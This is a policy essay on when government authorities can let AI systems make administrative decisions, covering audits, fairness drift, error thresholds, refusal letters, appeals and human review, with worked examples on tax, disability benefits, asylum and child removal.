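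Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026) classifies decisions as human, automated or hybrid, and each kind as bound or discretionary. A speed camera system that issues the fine itself makes an automated bound decision, while an official who grants a benefit after seeing an AI's score makes a hybrid one. Ferrari Zumbini argues that the less a person does, the stronger the other safeguards must be. If nobody considers the case before the decision takes effect, the authority must test the system rigorously and strictly limit its use beforehand, then make decisions easy to challenge and review the results regularly. In a hybrid decision, an official who departs from the machine's result must explain why, perhaps by pointing to something its analysis left out.

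An authority can use these categories to choose safeguards, but they don't settle which decisions to automate. American law on delegation comes closer to settling that. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, an earlier paper by Caputo, draws lessons from how Congress delegates power to agencies. Congress may delegate only for a limited purpose, and it must be very explicit about questions of great importance. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, but its lessons also apply to decisions about benefits. A legislature would name the decision it was delegating and keep some choices for itself, such as how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful grant.

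A Canadian federal directive described in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest levels of impact. This rule is easy to apply, but it keeps people in charge even where they make more of the most harmful mistakes than AI would. A better test may be whether the authority can undo a mistake. A tax office can repay an overcharged taxpayer with interest, but no authority can undo the torture of a refugee it sent home.

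### Evidence that the machine is good enough

Huq would give people a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. This standard is looser than statistical calibration. The right would also cover due process, privacy and equality, though Huq says scholars still need to work out what those require of an algorithm.

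Industry standards are a weak test, because every product on the market could be worse than the officials it would replace. An authority needs to compare the machine with those officials and also set a maximum error rate. An essay in Psyche on appeals reports that about 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings Michigan's unemployment software made by algorithm were false, as were about 44 percent of the findings made by people working with the system. A new machine that was wrong 40 percent of the time would be more accurate than those people but still unfit to accuse anyone of fraud.

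Lobel's six-point comparison of machines and people gives no rule for judging a machine that does better on some points and worse on others. Lobel also wants to assess whether a machine is ready separately from how it will affect jobs. In 2023 and 2024 California's governor vetoed bills that would have required human safety operators in self-driving trucks. Supporters of the 2023 bill wanted to protect 60,000 truckers' jobs as well as safety, but Lobel argues that a human override could make the trucks less safe. Separating the two questions is useful for judging the machine, but an authority about to dismiss its examiners can't ignore the effect on jobs, because those examiners would have to take over if the machine failed.

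The file that Caputo wants agencies to keep on each AI system would hold much of this evidence. It would record where the training data came from, how error rates differ between groups, what testers found when they deliberately tried to make the system fail, and what the supplier insists on keeping secret. It would also record whether officials who may depart from the system's output ever do. Even if the system had passed its audit, a claimant could win in court by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed.

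A legislature would still have to set the standard the AI must meet. The least controversial standard would require it to make fewer wrongful refusals and fewer wrongful grants than officials on the same cases, both overall and in every group large enough to test.

### Audits when the world changes

An AI system can become more or less fair after passing its tests, even if no one alters it. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied Cook County, Illinois, which replaced simple formulas and officials' manual adjustments with a machine-learning system for valuing homes. The county uses these values to set property tax, and the old ones were too high for cheap homes relative to expensive ones. In Chicago, where the county introduced the system in 2021, the average error fell from 40 to 28 percent and the bias against cheap homes fell by about half. In the southern suburbs, where the county introduced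 it in 2023, the same system had no detectable effect on the bias.

Liu attributes most of the difference to the housing market. Prices in the cheapest southern neighbourhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while assessed values did not change between reassessments. This removed some of the bias before the new system was introduced. Prices then stalled where they had risen fastest, and the system, which was trained on data from the boom, overvalued homes there.

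Caputo would require notice and an explanation when, for example, an update moved the approval rate past a preset limit or changed which evidence counted most. That rule alone would have missed the southern suburbs, where the market changed without any update to the model. Caputo's file also includes a plan for monitoring the system in use, with limits that trigger a review, and Liu's results suggest that monitoring is at least as important as notice of updates. A disability agency might review its system when a new illness appears, as long COVID did, or when a recession changes who applies.

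The auditors need to be independent, particularly where an agency gains from its own errors. According to Psyche, the Michigan agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million under the new software because the state imposed large penalties for fraud. Caputo suggests combining an agency's own audit unit with outside bodies, such as the Government Accountability Office, and a central review of the most important systems. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the leaders of expert agencies from being dismissed by the president. That strengthens the case for an auditor that works for Congress, as the Government Accountability Office does.

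### Withdrawing permission

Audits achieve little unless a bad result has consequences. Suppose a law lets a machine refuse claims as long as no more than 2 percent of its refusals are wrong. Each month, auditors investigate a random sample of 1,000 refusals from scratch. If they find 30 or more errors, officials take over all refusals until the agency has found and fixed the cause.

A machine that was wrong exactly 2 percent of the time would fail this check by chance about one month in 50. If its error rate doubled to 4 percent, it would have about a 96 percent chance of failing the next check. The auditors would still need separate samples for rare types of claims.

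Past decisions are harder to deal with. If a court cancelled every decision a faulty system had made, millions of people could have to wait for new ones, including many whom the fault never affected. Caputo would often let the decisions stand while the agency corrected the fault, but thinks a court might have to cancel them if the system had systematically refused people who qualified.

Taking over from the machine also requires staff. If the machine refuses 10,000 claims a month and the auditors investigate 1,000 of them, officials would need about ten times the auditors' capacity to replace it. An agency could narrow the gap by letting automatic approvals continue and training other employees to step in. Without such a plan, the agency would be under pressure to keep a failing machine running.

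### Telling people that a machine decided

Lobel opposes a general right to know that a machine made a decision, because the notice could make people distrust a system that works well. Ferrari Zumbini lists knowing that a machine made the decision as the first of five conditions for an effective appeal. The other four are enough information to challenge both the decision and the algorithm, judges with technical training or expert help, rules for handling technical evidence and trade secrets, and a suitable remedy.

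Lobel's concern is reasonable, because people tend to rate automated decisions as less fair. But a claimant who doesn't know that software read her file has less reason to suspect the mistakes software makes, such as merging two people's wage records. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) summarises British safeguards that already include giving people information about automated decisions, and an authority that can defend its system has little to gain from hiding it.

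Information about the model isn't enough, because, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out, an error can come from outside the model's internal logic. If the wages on the warehouse worker's record belong to somebody else, an account of how the model weighed them won't help her. The letter should list the facts the machine used and where each came from. Caputo's sample refusal letter also tells the claimant what evidence she would need to succeed on appeal.

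Even a claimant with a perfect letter may be unable to get a decision corrected. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists other obstacles, such as having nowhere to appeal, reviewers with no clear standards, and organisations that admit an error but never correct the record.

### Human review only on appeal

Having reviewers examine only the refusals that people appeal can be a better use of their time than having them check every decision, because people the machine wrongly refused are more likely to appeal than those it rightly refused.

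Suppose a machine refuses 100,000 claims and 6 percent of the refusals are wrong. Of the 6,000 people it wrongly refused, 2,400 (40 percent) appeal. Of the 94,000 it correctly refused, 4,700 (5 percent) appeal. The machine was therefore wrong in 2,400 of the 7,100 appealed cases, about 34 percent. If reviewers correct 30 percent of those errors, they correct 720. They increase total errors only if they also overturn more than 720 of the 4,700 correct refusals, about 15 percent.

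When the same reviewers check every result, the limit is only 1.9 percent. The limit on appeal is eight times as high because wrongly refused people are eight times as likely to appeal. The next table shows what happens when the other assumptions change but reviewers still correct 30 percent of errors.

| | Wrong refusals appealed | Correct refusals appealed | Share of appealed refusals that are wrong | Correct refusals reviewers can overturn before net harm |
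|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2,400 | 4,700 | 34% | 15% |
| Wronged people appeal no more than others (5%) | 300 | 4,700 | 6% | 1.9% |
| AI makes appeals easy (60% and 30% appeal) | 3,600 | 28,200 | 11% | 3.8% |
| Machine is wrong in only 1% of refusals | 400 | 4,950 | 7% | 2.4% |

Even in the original example, appeals correct only 720 of 6,000 errors, or 12 percent. The other 5,280 people remain wrongly refused, most of them because they never appealed. Appeals can't replace audits, because audits can find errors that nobody appealed.

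In the second row, people can't tell that a machine's error harmed them. A person can see that a letter lists the wrong wages, but may not know that a model misread their medical file. Others know about the error but are too ill to appeal. Huq expects wealth and education to affect who appeals, and adds that some people will give reviewers false information that is hard to detect. In Cook County, however, Liu's estimates of the gain for cheaper homes were nearly identical before and after appeals.

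Huq considers allowing appeals only from people who narrowly missed the machine's cut-off, but doubts that even this would reduce errors. The restriction would also exclude some people with the strongest cases. If the machine has the wrong person's wages, for example, it may refuse a claim by a wide margin.

The third row is becoming more realistic. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions that officials or other reputable sources attributed to AI. Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025. The data can't prove that AI caused the surges. In almost all of them, people used a language model to write the text and did the rest themselves, so AI that files appeals from start to finish could increase demand much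 further.

When appeals are easier, reviewers in the table correct 1,080 wrongful refusals instead of 720, but they have 31,800 appeals to read instead of 7,100. Without more staff, they would have less than a quarter of the time for each appeal and would probably make more mistakes. Charging a fee is one of the quickest ways to reduce the number of appeals, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that such measures often make access less equal. They recommend preparing earlier, for example by building digital identity checks into the most exposed services. These checks would stop fake or duplicate appeals, but not well-written appeals from real claimants with weak cases.

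### Whether a less reliable person should overrule the machine

A reviewer who is wrong 10 percent of the time can still correct more errors than they introduce when overruling a machine that is wrong 6 percent of the time. Those rates are averages over all cases, and the machine was wrong in 34 percent of the appealed ones. A reviewer who decided all 7,100 appeals afresh and got 10 percent wrong would leave 710 errors instead of 2,400. But if the machine is wrong in only 1 percent of refusals, the same reviewer would leave 535 errors in the 5,350 appealed cases, where the machine had made 400. Appealed cases may also be harder than average for people, which would make the reviewer's results worse.

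Huq cites federal sentencing as a warning. In 2005 the Supreme Court freed judges from binding guidelines, which Huq describes as a very elementary algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities also grew. But the judges had gained discretion over every sentence, so the example is more relevant to letting reviewers substitute their own opinion than to letting them correct a mistake.

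Courts regularly overrule agencies that know more than the judges do. According to *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, judges do this by checking the agency's process. They ask whether the agency gave its true reasons and considered all the evidence, even if they can't judge whether its conclusion was right.

A benefits reviewer could have a similarly limited power. She could overturn a refusal if the machine had misread or ignored a document, used the wrong record or misapplied the law, or if the claimant brought new evidence, but not just because she would have given the same evidence more weight. If reviewers kept disagreeing with the machine's treatment of one kind of evidence, auditors could investigate whether it was systematically wrong. Under this rule a less accurate person can safely overrule a more accurate machine, because she acts only on a specific error or new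 evidence.

### Automating the appeal

An automated appeal would have to do more than rerun the same model on the same file. It could ask the warehouse worker what she thinks is wrong with the decision, request the missing scan and decide again with the new evidence. Caputo suggests that agencies use AI to tell claimants what evidence would help and when their deadlines are.

An agency could let the system reverse its own refusals but have a person decide every appeal the system would reject. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, sets out a similar rule, under which the system can queue cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". This protects claimants but does little to reduce the work created by appeals drafted in bulk, since most of those fail and would still reach a person. An agency with too many appeals could let the system reject them at first,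 provided that anyone who persists gets a human reviewer.

Removing that last human reviewer would be a mistake even if the automated appeal were very accurate. A second model may make the same errors as the first, and claimants could show that both had misapplied the law only by going to court.

A successful appeal should also help people who didn't appeal. Ferrari Zumbini sees an emerging right to an "algorithmic appeal", in which people challenge the algorithm as well as its decision. If one claimant proves that the machine misreads a rare type of pension, the agency can find everyone with that pension and decide their claims again. This partly answers Huq's objection that correcting individual cases delays repairs to the whole system.

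### An income tax assessment

Calculating income tax comes closest to meeting all of these conditions. Auditors can establish the right answer, the office can refund an overpayment, and an AI-written program got every return right in one test. A tax office could therefore assess complete returns without an official if it showed taxpayers the calculation and the source of each figure, gave them access to a person on request, and audited a random sample. The office should retest the program whenever tax law changes.

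The permission shouldn't automatically extend to everything else the office does. AI still does worse when taxpayers leave out information. Waiving a penalty involves discretion, and Ferrari Zumbini notes that British courts may find an authority's policy unlawful if it applies a rigid rule where the law requires individual judgement.

### A disability benefit

An agency could let a machine check the warehouse worker's earnings and approve the clearest medical claims. It shouldn't yet let the machine refuse claims on medical grounds, since nobody has shown that current models judge such claims better than examiners do. The legal criteria may need to be clearer before anyone can test whether they do.

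If a test showed that a model made fewer wrongful refusals than examiners in every large group of claimants, keeping an examiner on each refusal would be hard to justify on grounds of accuracy. Review on appeal could replace it, but claimants would need more help than most get now, because those most entitled to the benefit may be the least able to appeal. The agency could phone everyone it refused, offer to file their appeals, and have auditors check refusals that nobody challenged.

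### An asylum claim

Asylum claims fail the conditions on evidence and on reversibility. There is no good record of correct answers to test a machine against, and if a country wrongly sends someone back, an appeal may come too late. Applicants also may not understand the language of the refusal letter or know what evidence would help.

Lobel could fairly reply that officials decide these claims inconsistently, so refusing to use a better machine also leads to deaths. An authority could address this without letting the machine refuse anyone. It could run the machine alongside its officials and send a case to a second official whenever the first would refuse a claim that the machine would grant. This could prevent wrongful refusals, and the disagreements would help researchers find out how good the machine is. Automatic approval might be reasonable for groups who almost always qualify, once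 officials had checked their identity.

### The removal of a child

For benefits and asylum, an authority can limit the danger by letting the AI system approve applications but not refuse them. Neither answer is safe when the decision is whether to take a child from their parents, because removing a child from a safe home and leaving one with a violent parent both do serious harm.

Appeals would also be a misleading measure of the machine's errors. Parents can challenge a removal, but when the authority wrongly leaves a young child at home, the child can't appeal and the parents won't. A machine that removed too few children could therefore have very few of its decisions overturned. Testing it on past cases is difficult too, because nobody knows what would have happened to the removed children if they had stayed at home.

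Lobel cites a study by Amit Haim in which algorithmic tools made child welfare caseworkers better at their jobs and reduced the risk of invasive investigations. The study supports giving caseworkers such tools, but the caseworkers still made the decisions. Someone also has to visit the home and talk to the child, so letting a machine decide alone would save relatively little work.

Deciding how much danger justifies breaking up a family is a value judgment of the kind Caputo would reserve for people. A legislature could make that judgment in advance by setting a risk threshold in law. But an authority would still need evidence that the machine estimated the risk correctly, including in the kinds of cases where officials have always removed the child.
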